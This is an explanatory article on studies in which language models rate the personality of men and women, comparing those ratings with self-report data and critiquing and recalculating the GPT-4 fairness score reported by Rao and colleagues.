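# How Language Models Rate the Personality of Men and Women, Compared with People's Self-Reports

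## Personality scales, self-reports and ratings by a language model

Language models are programs that learn from large collections of text to predict and produce words, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. In recent years researchers have asked these models to judge personality traits, such as how anxious, sociable or organised people are. The models rate men or women in general, or one person whose writing the researcher supplies. The researchers then check whether the ratings differ by gender. The answer matters to employers because some already use language models to infer traits from job applications and interviews, as Shrestha, Tay and Srinivasan note in *Robust Bias Detection in MLMs and its Application to Human Trait Ratings* (2025).

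Psychologists have measured personality differences between men and women for decades, mostly with questionnaires that people fill in about themselves. A woman's description of herself and a language model's rating of "women" are different kinds of score, so a mismatch between them is not necessarily bias. Whether it means anything depends on how each score was produced.

### The questionnaires

Most personality research uses the Big Five, five broad traits on which everyone falls somewhere between low and high. The sample items below come from a 50-item questionnaire published by the International Personality Item Pool (IPIP), a public-domain collection of personality questionnaire items.

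| Trait | High scorers tend to be | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | imaginative, curious | "Have a vivid imagination" |
| Conscientiousness | organised, dependable | "Am always prepared" |
| Extraversion | sociable, energetic | "Am the life of the party" |
| Agreeableness | warm, considerate | "Sympathize with others' feelings" |
| Neuroticism | prone to worry and low mood | "Get stressed out easily" |

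This questionnaire scores neuroticism in reverse, as emotional stability, so a finding that women score lower on emotional stability means the same as a finding that they score higher on neuroticism.

People rate each statement on a five-point scale from 1 ("very inaccurate") to 5 ("very accurate"). Scoring is reversed for statements that indicate a low level of the trait, so answering "very inaccurate" to "Don't talk a lot" scores 5 for extraversion. Under IPIP's scoring rule, the researcher then adds up the numbers, so a trait with ten items gets a total between 10 and 50.

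The mix of forward and backward items matters if a respondent, human or machine, tends to agree with statements. Someone who marked "very accurate" for every item on the IPIP form would get 30 for extraversion, the exact midpoint, because five of its ten items are scored forward and five backward. The same person would get 18 for emotional stability and look rather neurotic, because eight of its ten items describe distress.

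IPIP's sample form instructs people to describe themselves in comparison with others of their own sex and roughly their own age. A woman who followed this instruction exactly would report how anxious she is compared with other women, so the data would lose much of any difference between women and men. Many people presumably don't follow it exactly, but a model that rates "women" and "men" without such an instruction is still doing a slightly different task.

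Longer questionnaires split each trait into narrower facets. The 60-item questionnaire that Maples, Williamson and colleagues present in *The IPIP-NEO-60*, for example, includes vulnerability as one of six facets of neuroticism. One of the vulnerability items is "Remain calm under pressure", and agreeing with it lowers the score. Women tend to score higher on warmth and men on assertiveness, which are both part of extraversion, so the gap on the whole trait depends partly on which facets a questionnaire emphasises, as Löckenhoff, Chan and colleagues note in *Gender Stereotypes of Personality* (2014).

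The experiments with language models also use two other instruments. One is HEXACO, which has six factors and adds honesty-humility. Lee and Ashton, in *The HEXACO Personality Inventory*, define this factor by a reluctance to manipulate others, break rules or claim special status. HEXACO also replaces neuroticism with emotionality, which covers fearfulness, a need for support and sentimental attachment. A quick temper counts as low agreeableness rather than as part of emotionality.

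The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator sorts people into 16 types by four either-or preferences, such as thinking or feeling. The Myers & Briggs Foundation says in its *Myers-Briggs Overview* that the indicator does not measure traits. *Reinterpreting the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator from the perspective of the five-factor model* (1989) compared the indicator with a Big Five questionnaire in 468 adults and found no support for distinct types, though the four preferences captured parts of four of the Big Five traits.

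The free online test 16Personalities uses the same four-letter codes as the Myers-Briggs and is easy to confuse with it. Its makers say it reworks the Big Five, reports percentages along each scale, and adds a fifth scale for self-confidence and sensitivity to stress. In *Can ChatGPT Assess Human Personalities?*, Rao, Leung and Miao (2023) call their questionnaire Myers-Briggs but take its five scales from 16Personalities.

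### Who rates whom

When a woman rates how well the statement about staying calm under pressure describes her, her answer is a self-report. When her husband or a colleague rates how well it describes her, the answer is an observer report. A rating of how calm women are likely to be is a group rating, which measures the rater's belief about women in general and doesn't describe a particular woman.

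Many questionnaires have both a self-report and an observer form. *Psychometric Properties of the HEXACO-100* (Lee and Ashton, 2016) describes both forms for HEXACO. Ratings of groups need different wording. Löckenhoff and colleagues collected such ratings from 3,323 people in 26 nations, randomly assigning each person to rate either males or females. A Swiss participant, for instance, rated whether adolescent boys in Switzerland are likely to be "anxious, nervous, worrying" or "at ease, calm, relaxed" by choosing a point on a scale between the two.

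A belief about a group can be widely shared and still be wrong. Italians in the north and the south agree that southerners are warm and easy-going and northerners cold and organised, yet when people rate actual individuals the two regions' profiles cannot be told apart, according to *Conceptual and methodological issues in the study of the personality-and-culture relationship*. (Beliefs about men and women do better against the measurements.)

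Researchers can ask a language model for scores similar to each of these. The group rating is the easiest to imitate. Rao and colleagues, for example, replaced "You" with "Men" in the item "You usually stay calm, even under a lot of pressure", so that the model rated men in general.

A researcher can get the equivalent of an observer report from a language model by giving it text by a real person and asking how well a statement such as "remains calm under pressure" describes the writer. The model then has evidence about a particular person, and its ratings can be checked against that person's self-report. *Can ChatGPT Read Who You Are?* (2023) used this approach with short texts in Czech and compared ChatGPT's ratings with the writers' own.

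The self-report is awkward to use with a language model. When Rao and colleagues gave ChatGPT the original "You" version, it replied that it had no personal experiences or emotions and could neither agree nor disagree. A researcher can get around this with a persona prompt, which instructs the model to answer as, say, a woman of 40. The model will then rate "I remain calm under pressure" in the first person, and the output looks just like a completed form. But it is the model's estimate of how such a woman would answer, not a real woman's self-report, which makes it similar to the group rating.

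If a model rates men as calmer than men rate themselves, there are at least two possible explanations. The model's ratings may differ from how people generally rate men, or they may match people's ratings, which may themselves differ from men's self-reports. To tell which explanation is right, a researcher needs people's ratings of men as a group as well as men's self-reports.

### Cohen's d and correlation

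Suppose women average 34 and men 31 on a ten-question agreeableness scale that runs from 10 to 50. Whether three points is a large gap depends on how much people vary, which is usually measured by the standard deviation, roughly the distance of a typical score from the average. If the standard deviation is 6 points within each group, then Cohen's d, the gap divided by the standard deviation, is 3 / 6 = 0.5. If a researcher averages the ten answers instead of adding them, the gap is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.6, so d is still 0.5. Researchers can therefore use d to compare gaps across questionnaires with different scales.

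Here a positive d means that women score higher. *Personality traits across countries* uses the opposite sign convention, so its d of −0.54 for neuroticism means that women scored higher.

By Löckenhoff and colleagues' reading of the literature, a d of 0.5 is about as large as gender gaps on the Big Five usually get. Even at that size, men's and women's scores overlap heavily. If scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, the two curves share about 80% of their area. If women have the higher average, about 31% of men score above the average woman, and a randomly chosen woman scores higher than a randomly chosen man about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if sex made no difference. With a d of 0.2, the curves share 92% of their area and the woman scores higher about 56% of the time. An employer could learn almost nothing about an individual applicant from an average difference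 that small, even if the difference is real and appears in every large sample.

Shrestha and colleagues argue that studies of bias in language models too often report the raw difference and ignore the spread around it. They are right, but with models it also matters which spread is used. In self-reports, the standard deviation measures how much people differ. If a researcher asks a chatbot the same question about "women" twenty times, the standard deviation measures how much the chatbot's answers vary. Suppose the answers average 4.0 for women and 3.8 for men on a five-point scale, with a standard deviation of only 0.1 from run to run. Dividing the gap of 0.2 by 0.1 gives a d of 2, which would be extraordinarily large for a difference between people. Dividing the same gap by a human standard deviation of 0.6 gives 0.33.

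Cohen's d compares groups. To check whether a model also puts individuals in the right order, researchers use correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of scores have a perfect rising straight-line relation, and 0 means that they have no straight-line relation. Researchers calculate it by converting each score to a standard score, which is its distance from the average in standard deviations, then multiplying each person's two standard scores and averaging the products. In this invented example the self-reports average 30 and the model's ratings average 38, both with a standard deviation of 4.

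| Person | Self-report | Model rating | Standard scores | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 24 | 36 | −1.5 and −0.5 | 0.75 |
| Ben | 28 | 32 | −0.5 and −1.5 | 0.75 |
| Carla | 30 | 40 | 0 and 0.5 | 0 |
| David | 32 | 38 | 0.5 and 0 | 0 |
| Emma | 36 | 44 | 1.5 and 1.5 | 2.25 |

The products add up to 3.75, and dividing by five, the number of people, gives a correlation of 0.75. That is high, even though the model rated all five people above their self-reports, by 8 points on average. This average difference doesn't affect the correlation, because adding the same number to all of a model's ratings doesn't change their standard scores.

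We shouldn't expect a model's ratings to correlate perfectly with people's self-reports, because ratings by people who know them well don't come close. In *How are personality trait and profile agreement related?*, Allik, Borkenau and colleagues (2015) had 4,115 people in four European samples describe themselves on a 240-item questionnaire, and had someone who knew each person answer the same items about them. Self-reports and observer reports typically correlated at around 0.4. The correlation was highest for assertiveness, at 0.56, and lowest for openness to values, at 0.32. A model that reached 0.4 from a few pages of someone's writing would match their self-report about as well as a friend or relative does.

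### What researchers mean by gender bias

Studies in this field use "gender bias" in three ways, often without saying which. Some count any gap between a model's ratings of men and of women as bias. Rao and colleagues, for example, hold that a fair model should rate "men" and "women" similarly when it knows nothing else about them, and their fairness score rises as the two sets of ratings converge. Others look for a gap that differs from a human benchmark they have chosen. Shrestha and colleagues do some of each, labelling gaps in the models' scores as bias and then comparing them with what psychologists have found in people. In the third sense, a model is biased if its ratings are less accurate for one gender than for the other.

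A model's ratings can be called biased if they show any gap between women and men, or only if that gap differs from the one in people's self-reports. These two definitions can lead to opposite conclusions about the same ratings. Suppose women's self-reports of agreeableness average 0.4 standard deviations above men's. A model that rates women 0.4 above men on the same scale is biased under the first definition but not the second. A model that rates women and men the same is unbiased under the first definition, but differs from the self-reports by 0.4 standard deviations.

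How to judge a model's ratings of men and women depends on what the model is used for. A company simulating a survey of the public will get wrong results if the model erases a real difference between the sexes. But if the company is screening applicants and the model's only information about one of them is that she is a woman, even a gap that matches the population average is hard to defend, because men's and women's scores overlap so much that the average is very weak evidence about her.

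The choice of benchmark can also reverse the result. Löckenhoff and colleagues found that people rate the typical woman as somewhat more open to ideas than the typical man, whereas men score higher in self-reports. A model that rated women slightly higher would match people's beliefs about the typical man and woman but contradict their self-reports.

A model can also be less accurate for one gender even when it gets the average gap between men and women right. Its ratings of people based on their posts might reproduce that gap exactly, yet correlate at 0.4 with the men's self-reports and only 0.2 with the women's. Conversely, a model can rank people equally well within each gender but get the average gap wrong. If its agreeableness ratings had no gender gap, adding five points to every woman's score would create a five-point gap without changing the correlation among women. A researcher who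 checked only the correlations for each gender would report no bias.

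## How men and women rate themselves, and what people believe about them

In nearly every large survey, women's self-reports average higher than men's on agreeableness and neuroticism. The gaps on extraversion, openness and conscientiousness are small and vary between studies.

One standard set of figures comes from Costa, Terracciano and McCrae, who in 2001 compiled questionnaires from 22,642 college-aged people and older adults in 26 nations. In Löckenhoff and colleagues' summary of these data, women scored higher than men on neuroticism (d = 0.48) and agreeableness (0.45). Women also scored higher on extraversion (0.18), conscientiousness (0.11) and openness (0.09), but gaps this small are hard to notice in daily life. With a d of 0.1, a randomly chosen woman outscores a randomly chosen man about 53% of the time.

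*Revisiting Gender Differences in Personality* (Rammstedt et al., 2025) probably has the best figures for adults in general, because its samples represent each country's adult population. Among 143,313 people in 27 countries, it found gaps of 0.40 for neuroticism and 0.35 for agreeableness, and none for extraversion. Results for the smaller gaps differ across other large samples. In self-reports from 17,637 people in 55 nations, women scored higher than men on extraversion and conscientiousness in most countries. *Gender differences in personality across the ten aspects of the Big Five* (Weisberg, DeYoung and Hirsh, 2011) found a small gap for extraversion but none for conscientiousness or openness among 2,643 people, most of them in Canada and the United States.

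The broad pattern is also old. *Gender Differences in Personality* (Feingold, 1994) pooled studies published between 1958 and 1992 and published norms for well-known questionnaires going back to 1940. Men were more assertive, while women were more anxious, more trusting and, above all, more tender-minded.

The size of the gaps varies with country and age. Rammstedt's team found larger gaps in more individualistic countries, and *Sex differences in personality are larger in gender equal countries* (2019) reports a correlation of 0.69 between a country's gender equality and the overall personality difference between its men and women. In Weisberg and colleagues' sample, the neuroticism gap was widest among the young and seemed to reverse among the oldest, while the agreeableness gap grew with age. So if a researcher asks a language model to rate "women" without giving a country or an age, there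 is no single correct human figure to compare the answer with.

### Differences that cancel out

Men and women can differ only slightly on a broad trait but more on its facets. In the data that Costa and colleagues compiled, women scored higher on four facets of extraversion: warmth (0.27), positive emotions (0.24), gregariousness (0.18) and activity (0.09). Men scored higher on excitement seeking (0.29) and assertiveness (0.19). The six gaps average 0.05 if we keep their signs and 0.21 if we ignore them.

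Openness shows the same pattern. Women reported more interest in art and beauty (0.36) and more attention to feelings (0.31), while men reported more interest in ideas (0.22).

Weisberg and colleagues looked systematically for gender gaps that run in opposite directions within a single trait. They split each Big Five trait into two "aspects", which are broader than facets, and measured each aspect with ten items. Within extraversion, women scored higher on enthusiasm and men on assertiveness. Within openness, women scored higher on openness proper and men on intellect. On raw scores, men and women differed on nine of the ten aspects but on only three of the five broad traits.

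The exception was industriousness, which is half of conscientiousness. Women scored higher on the other half, orderliness, and because the two aspects correlate, this could have hidden a difference in industriousness. Weisberg and colleagues therefore predicted each person's industriousness from their orderliness and compared men and women on the part that the prediction missed. They found that among men and women who are equally orderly, the men describe themselves as slightly more industrious. When they adjusted volatility, the irritable side of neuroticism, for withdrawal, the anxious and depressive side, the gap between men and women disappeared.

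If a model and a group of people answer questionnaires with different mixes of facets, their results for extraversion could differ even if their results for every facet match.

### Small gaps or one large distance?

Psychologists disagree about whether these gaps amount to a large difference overall. Janet Hyde's "gender similarities hypothesis" holds that men and women are alike on most psychological variables, and her review of earlier meta-analyses classed the personality gaps as small. Del Giudice, Booth and Irwing replied in *The Distance Between Mars and Venus* (2012) that looking at one trait at a time understates the difference, because several small gaps can add up.

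They combined the gaps using Mahalanobis' D, which extends Cohen's d to many traits at once. If women score 0.4 standard deviations higher on each of two uncorrelated traits, the average woman and the average man are √(0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.57 apart, by the Pythagorean theorem. If the two traits correlate at −0.3, so that people high on one tend to be low on the other, the distance rises to 0.68, because scoring high on both is more unusual. The general formula is D² = dᵀS⁻¹d, where d is the list of gaps and S is the table of correlations between the traits.

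Del Giudice and colleagues calculated D for 10,261 Americans who had completed the 16PF, a questionnaire with 15 personality scales. They used a statistical model to remove measurement error, which makes differences between groups look smaller than they are. They found a D of 2.71 and an overlap of only 10% between men and women.

The 10% overlap is the area the two distributions share, divided by the total area they cover together. The more common measure is the share of each group's distribution that overlaps the other's, which is about 18% for a D of 2.71. Much of the distance comes from a single scale, sensitivity, which contrasts sentimental people with utilitarian ones and had a raw gap of 1.34. Without that scale, D falls to 1.71.

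Other questionnaires give much smaller distances. D was 0.94 when Del Giudice and colleagues applied the same formula to Weisberg's ten aspects, and 0.98 for a set of Big Five scores from undergraduates. Both figures are already corrected for measurement error, so the choice of questionnaire seems to account for much of the 2.71.

A more basic problem with using D to settle the argument with Hyde is that adding a trait can raise D or leave it unchanged, but can't lower it, so a researcher who measures enough traits will tend to get a large number. D also doesn't show which traits differ or in which direction. A large D means that someone who knew a person's whole profile could guess their gender fairly well, but men and women might still differ little in how anxious or organised they are. This matters when a company uses a model to score applicants, because each rating might differ only slightly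 between men and women, yet the full set could still reveal an applicant's gender.

### Why the gap in emotionality is so large

The largest gap on any widely used broad trait is for emotionality, the HEXACO factor that takes the place of neuroticism. In 2020 Lee and Ashton, who developed the HEXACO questionnaire, published self-reports that 347,192 people in 48 countries had given online. Women scored higher on emotionality by an average d of 0.84. The gap ranged from 0.41 in Korea to 1.19 in Argentina and was 0.98 in the United States. (An audit of six chatbots later used these figures as its human benchmark.)

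With a difference of 0.98 standard deviations, about 16% of men score above the average woman, and a randomly chosen woman scores higher than a randomly chosen man about 76% of the time. With the Korean difference of 0.41, the woman scores higher about 61% of the time, which is close to what we'd expect for neuroticism.

*Gender and the HEXACO model of personality* (Morales, 2020) found similar results in a meta-analysis of 78 samples with 135,959 people. Women scored higher on emotionality, with a corrected gap of 1.03, and on honesty-humility, with a gap of 0.45. The gaps on the other four factors were between −0.03 and 0.16.

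Men and women probably differ more on emotionality than on neuroticism because of what the two scales include. Neuroticism combines facets with fairly large gaps, such as anxiety (0.38) and vulnerability (0.36), and facets with smaller gaps, such as anger (0.15) and impulsiveness (0.17). Emotionality includes anxiety but not anger, and women tend to score higher than men on all of its facets.

The sentimental side of HEXACO emotionality also includes some of the tenderness that the Big Five counts as agreeableness. Consistent with this, the gender gap in HEXACO agreeableness was −0.01 in Morales's results, whereas agreeableness has one of the two largest gaps in the Big Five. A model that rated women as far more emotional than men but no more agreeable would match people's HEXACO self-reports but contradict their Big Five ones.

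### How accurate are people's beliefs?

Löckenhoff and colleagues provide the best available comparison between beliefs and measured gaps. Each of their raters judged either typical males or typical females in their own country, rating adolescents, adults and old people on 30 items, one for each facet of the Big Five. The table compares these beliefs with the self-reports that Costa and colleagues compiled and with observer reports on more than 16,000 adolescents and adults by people who knew them well. Positive numbers mean higher scores for women.

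| Trait or facet | Self-reports | Observer reports | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 0.48 | 0.43 | 0.26 |
| Agreeableness | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Extraversion | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Conscientiousness | 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| Openness | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.26 |
| *Anxiety* | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.20 |
| *Assertiveness* | −0.19 | −0.03 | −0.16 |
| *Order* | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.41 |
| *Competence* | −0.13 | 0.00 | 0.09 |
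| *Openness to ideas* | −0.22 | −0.16 | 0.10 |

People mostly got the direction right. Beliefs and self-reports pointed the same way on 25 of the 30 facets. Across those facets, the gaps people believed in correlated at 0.47 with the gaps in self-reports and at 0.67 with the gaps in observer reports, though the difference between these two correlations was not statistically significant. Even self-reports and observer reports correlated at only 0.78, so 0.67 is a good result. (These correlations show whether people know *which* facets have the larger gaps. They say nothing about how well anyone can judge a particular man or woman.)

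Löckenhoff and colleagues also concluded that people did not exaggerate. The average gap over the 30 facets, ignoring direction, was 0.17 in beliefs, 0.20 in self-reports and 0.17 in observer reports. This conclusion is less certain than it looks, because the gaps are measured in different standard deviations. The standard deviation for beliefs reflects how much raters disagree about typical people, rather than how much people differ. Using a single item per facet also gives noisy answers, and noise increases the standard deviation and shrinks the gap. People may therefore exaggerate somewhat more than 0.17 suggests. The correlations are less affected, because scaling the gaps for all 30 facets by the same factor would not change them.

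People underestimated the gap between men and women in neuroticism, perhaps badly. The 0.26 in the table comes from a weighted formula, and a plain average of the six neuroticism facets gives only 0.03 for beliefs, compared with 0.26 for self-reports. People also overestimated how much more conscientious women are, especially how much tidier. Löckenhoff and colleagues suggest that others can easily see whether someone is organised, while worry is mostly private.

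There are other reasons not to treat these beliefs as fixed. Most of the raters were students in their early twenties, who may hold more egalitarian views than other people. Accuracy was measured for the average of many raters, and any one person's stereotype is likely to be much less accurate. Beliefs also varied by country. The American pattern correlated at 0.87 with the average of the other nations, while the Indian pattern was unrelated to it. Raters also thought that gender made only about half as much difference among old people as among adults.

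The form of the question seems to matter too. Löckenhoff and colleagues describe an earlier study in 25 nations whose participants decided, for each adjective on a list, whether men or women scored higher, and they placed women *lower* on openness and conscientiousness. Raters who describe only one gender don't have to contrast the two, which may explain part of the disagreement. A model may likewise give a different stereotype when asked to compare men with women than when asked about each separately.

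### Rating oneself and rating one's own gender

Löckenhoff and colleagues took their self-reports from a different group of people, who had answered a different questionnaire. In *The Multiple Dimensions of Gender Stereotypes*, Hentschel, Heilman and Peus (2019) avoided this problem by having 628 Americans describe men, women or themselves on the same scales. The scales covered agency (assertiveness, independence and competence) and communality (concern for others, sociability and emotional sensitivity). These aren't Big Five traits, but assertiveness is a facet of extraversion, and communality overlaps with agreeableness and warmth.

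Both men and women described women as more communal than men. They differed on agency. Male raters generally saw women as less agentic. Female raters saw women as less assertive than men, but as equally independent and equally competent as leaders. Neither saw a difference in practical competence, the ability to get things done. This is awkward for anyone who wants a single figure for "what people believe", since the answer depends partly on whether men or women do the rating. (The raters in the 26-nation study showed no significant difference of this kind.)

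The self-descriptions were stereotypical in some respects. Men's self-ratings were higher in agency and women's were higher in communion, but they did not differ in independence, practical competence or sociability. *Gender Differences in Agency and Communion across 137 Nations* (Berkessel, Salwender and colleagues, 2024) found gaps in the same directions among 6.4 million people and described both as slight.

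More unusually, people rated themselves differently from their own gender in general. Women rated themselves as less assertive and less competent as leaders than women in general, and men rated themselves as more communal than men in general. Whether stereotypes exaggerate therefore depends on the trait. A model that rated men as less communal than men rate themselves might be repeating what men believe about other men.

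### Why self-reports are an imperfect standard

Researchers often treat self-reports as the truth about men and women, but several things can distort them.

People may compare themselves with others of their own gender even without an instruction like IPIP's to do so, which would shrink the reported gap. Löckenhoff and colleagues mention this as one possible reason gaps look smaller in some countries. Where men and women lead more separate lives, people may judge themselves only against their own gender.

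The wish to look good can also affect men's and women's answers differently. Weisberg and colleagues found that men who answered in a laboratory reported more compassion than men who answered online, while women's answers were the same in both settings, so the gender gap was larger online. The researchers suspect that men in the laboratory were trying to make a good impression, but participants were not randomly assigned to a setting, so different kinds of men may have ended up in each.

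Men score higher than women on intellect, which partly reflects how clever people think they are, yet men and women hardly differ in measured general intelligence. Weisberg and colleagues think the gap in intellect scores probably reflects men's greater confidence. If a model rated men and women equally on intellect, its ratings would differ from self-reports but might be closer to the truth.

Another possibility is that the questions work differently for men and women, so that a man and a woman with the same level of a trait give different answers. Morales tested the HEXACO for this and found that the gaps reflect differences in the traits rather than in how the questions work. The 16PF's 15 narrow scales also passed this kind of test, but its five broad scales, which resemble the Big Five, failed.

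Finally, people may apply gender stereotypes to themselves. A woman rating how anxious she is "in general" can't recall every anxious or calm hour of the past few years, so she may rely partly on what she believes about women. *Gender Differences in Personality Traits and Average Personality States* (2025) tries to avoid this kind of bias with experience sampling, in which people report how they are at particular moments and researchers average the answers. These reports require less memory and leave less room for general beliefs.

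Self-presentation can't be the whole explanation, because ratings by people who know the person well show a neuroticism gap of 0.43 between men and women, close to the 0.48 in self-reports. But observers hold stereotypes too, and Löckenhoff and colleagues warn that these may have inflated the agreement between beliefs and measurements. The same warning applies to language models, which learn from text that people wrote. If common beliefs about women influence both that text and how women describe themselves, a model that had learned only the stereotype would still match women's self-reports to some extent.

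## GPT-4 rates "men" and "women" on a Myers-Briggs questionnaire

Rao and colleagues released their study in March 2023 and describe it as the first to have language models assess people's personalities. Earlier researchers had used personality tests to assess the models themselves. The study used InstructGPT (a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions), the ChatGPT of early 2023, and the original GPT-4. All three are long out of date, so the results are now of historical interest. But the method is the simplest way to get a group rating from a model, and GPT-4's fairness score does not follow from its ratings of men and women.

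### From "you" to "men"

The researchers used the 16Personalities questionnaire, which has 60 statements, such as "You enjoy going to art museums", each with seven possible answers from "agree" to "disagree". They made three changes to it.

One precaution was to put the seven answer options in a new random order for every question and average the results of many runs, because a model may pick an option for its place in the list. In one of the researchers' examples, ChatGPT rated the statement "People struggle with deadlines" generally correct when the options ran in order from "correct" to "wrong", but neither correct nor wrong when they were jumbled. InstructGPT's answer changed in the same way, while GPT-4 chose "generally correct" both times. Shuffling stops one particular order from pushing all the answers the same way, but it doesn't make any single answer more reliable.

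They also replaced "you" in each statement with the name of a group, such as "men", "women", "barbers" or "accountants". The models rated each group in separate runs, so they were not asked to compare men and women, and neither were the participants in Löckenhoff and colleagues' survey.

When the researchers asked ChatGPT how far it agreed that men usually stay calm under pressure, it stayed neutral, just as it had with the "you" version. To get around this, they asked whether the statement was *correct*, with options from "correct" through "partially correct" to "wrong", and asked for a reason. ChatGPT answered that the statement was "partially wrong", since some men stay calm and others struggle with stress.

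Rao and colleagues call the new wording essentially equivalent to the old one, which is doubtful. Someone who partly disagrees with "You usually stay calm" is describing their own temperament. When a model rates "Men usually stay calm" as partially wrong, the answer may reflect an association between men and nervousness, or only the fact that men differ from one another, and it gets the same score either way. A model trained to avoid generalising about men and women could place both near the middle of every scale, and would then look fair whatever associations it had learned.

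The researchers chose groups because the models had trouble with individuals. When they asked whether Barack Obama regularly makes new friends, ChatGPT replied that it couldn't tell without more information and suggested the neutral answer, though it rated men in general without any such information.

### Five scales and a fairness score

Each model answered the whole questionnaire 15 times for each group. Rao and colleagues' code submits the answers to the 16Personalities website, which returns a type and a percentage on each of five scales. The descriptions below follow 16Personalities' *Our Framework*.

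| One end of the scale | The other end |
|---|---|
| Extraverted: enjoys group activities | Introverted: prefers solitary ones |
| Intuitive: imaginative, curious | Observant: practical, down-to-earth |
| Thinking: puts logic before emotion | Feeling: sensitive, empathic |
| Judging: organised, decisive | Prospecting: flexible, good at improvising |
| Assertive: self-assured, even-tempered | Turbulent: self-conscious, sensitive to stress |

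The scores for the two ends of a scale always add up to 100, so a feeling score of 58 means a thinking score of 42.

To compare two sets of scores, the researchers treat the five percentages as coordinates and measure the straight-line distance between them. That means squaring the difference on each scale, adding up the five squares and taking the square root. They use this distance first to measure how much a model's ratings of one group vary from run to run:

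consistency = 100 / (100 + average distance of the runs from their mean)

Consistency would be 1 if all 15 runs gave the same scores. GPT-4's consistency was 0.927 for men and 0.911 for women, so a typical run was about 8 points from the mean for men and 10 points for women.

The fairness score combines consistency with the distance between the average ratings of the two genders:

fairness = 100 × (consistency for men) × (consistency for women) / (100 + distance between men and women)

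Rao and colleagues calculated this score for men and women and again for boys and girls, then averaged the two. The averages were 0.753 for InstructGPT, 0.776 for ChatGPT and 0.778 for GPT-4, which would make the two newer models slightly fairer than the old one. (An earlier version of the paper gave InstructGPT 0.764. That revision is several times larger than the 0.002 between ChatGPT and GPT-4.)

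If GPT-4's average ratings of men and women had been identical, the distance would have been zero, but the score would still have been only 0.927 × 0.911 = 0.84, so a score of 0.78 doesn't mean the ratings were about three-quarters fair. InstructGPT's answers varied more, and identical average ratings would have given it a score of 0.80. GPT-4 could therefore rate men and women 5 points apart and get the same score InstructGPT would get for rating them exactly alike.

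The researchers say they include consistency because steadier ratings of each group contribute to the similarity between them. But a model whose answers vary at random is unreliable, which is a different fault from treating men and women differently. Because the score multiplies consistency by similarity, readers can't tell from it which fault a model has.

The bottom of the fairness score's range is also odd, because it is well above 0. If a perfectly consistent model gave men 100 on all five scales and women 0, the distance would be about 224 and the score 0.31. Realistic differences between models therefore change the score by only a few hundredths.

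### Commander and Protagonist

GPT-4's average scores corresponded to the "Commander" personality type for men and the "Protagonist" type for women. 16Personalities describes Commanders as bold, strong-willed leaders and Protagonists as charismatic, inspiring ones. The two types differ in only one of their four main letters, which stands for thinking or feeling. InstructGPT's scores gave the same types as GPT-4's, while ChatGPT's gave Commander for both men and women.

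The personality types sound more definite than the scores behind them. InstructGPT's men were classed as thinkers with a score of 50, which is on the dividing line. ChatGPT rated both men and women as Commanders, but all of its scores were between 50 and 55, so both groups were close to the dividing line on every trait. 16Personalities acknowledges that any theory based on types will struggle to describe people near that line.

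A label can also change from one run to the next. Rao and colleagues publish a single example run for "Men" with their code. It has a thinking score of 48, and the website classed it as a Protagonist, the type that women got from GPT-4's average scores.

Rao and colleagues noticed that ChatGPT and InstructGPT also classed "People" as Commanders. They speculate that training with human feedback taught the models to see humans as their leaders. The result may instead reflect how the types are named, since a model that leans even slightly towards extraverted, intuitive, thinking and judging will produce the type called "Commander". InstructGPT gave "People" a thinking score of 53, and ChatGPT gave a score of 51.

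ChatGPT's ratings of occupations were further from neutral. It gave accountants 68 for judging and mathematicians 64 for thinking. Since it can produce stereotypes with this questionnaire, its near-neutral ratings of men and women need another explanation. They might come from safety training that discourages generalisations about gender, or the model may not have learned different associations for the two words. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

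### Recalculating GPT-4's score

Rao and colleagues report a GPT-4 fairness score of 0.786 for men and women. We can check this using their published averages, which they round to whole numbers. In the fourth column below, every score refers to the same end of its scale. The last column compares women's feeling score directly with men's thinking score, as if the two measured the same thing.

| Scale | Men | Women | Difference | Difference with feeling set against thinking |
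|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraverted | 57 | 61 | 4 | 4 |
| Intuitive | 53 | 58 | 5 | 5 |
| Thinking | 55 | 42 (feeling 58) | 13 | 3 |
| Judging | 56 | 57 | 1 | 1 |
| Turbulent | 63 | 61 | 2 | 2 |
| Distance | | | 14.7 | 7.4 |
| Fairness score | | | 0.737 | 0.786 |

The published figure matches the last column to three decimal places. The researchers most likely took the number beside each letter and forgot that the letter had changed. Doing so would contradict their own definitions, because the formula requires thinking scores for both groups and their appendix explains how to convert a score from one end of a scale to the other.

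In general, this would be a serious mistake. If a model gave men 90 for thinking and women 90 for feeling, the difference would be 80 points, but this method would record it as zero.

Rounding can't explain the mismatch. Even with the most favourable unrounded scores, the distance would be at least 13 and the fairness score at most 0.75. The published description of the code covers a single run and its scoring but not the fairness calculation, so the explanation remains an inference from the numbers.

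The other two models don't help to settle it, because for them both methods give the same distance. InstructGPT's men had a thinking score of 50 and its women a feeling score of 55. Women's thinking score was therefore 45, which is 5 points from men's, and 55 is also 5 points from 50. Recalculating these models' scores does at least show that the rest of the arithmetic works:

| Model | Distance between men and women | Score if the distance were zero | Reported score | Recalculated score |
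|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 10.7 | 0.80 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
| ChatGPT | 2.2 | 0.82 | 0.796 | 0.799 |
| GPT-4 | 14.7 | 0.84 | 0.786 | 0.737 |

GPT-4 goes from nearly as fair as ChatGPT to nearly as unfair as InstructGPT. It had the largest distance between men and women of the three models, and distance is the part of the formula that concerns gender. Its score stays slightly above InstructGPT's only because its answers were more consistent.

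The correction also changes the overall ranking. The published average implies that GPT-4 scored 0.770 for boys and girls. If that score is right, GPT-4's average falls from 0.778 to about 0.753, the same as InstructGPT's. But Rao and colleagues don't give the trait scores for boys and girls, so readers can't check whether the same error affected that pair.

Random variation could explain the distance between men and women in ChatGPT's ratings, but the distances for InstructGPT and GPT-4 are too large for that. Averaging over 15 runs reduces random variation by a factor of about four (the square root of 15). Going by the consistency scores, and assuming that the runs were independent, a model with no real difference between men and women would still produce averages some 3 or 4 points apart. ChatGPT's distance of 2.2 is smaller than that, so there is no sign that it rated the two differently.

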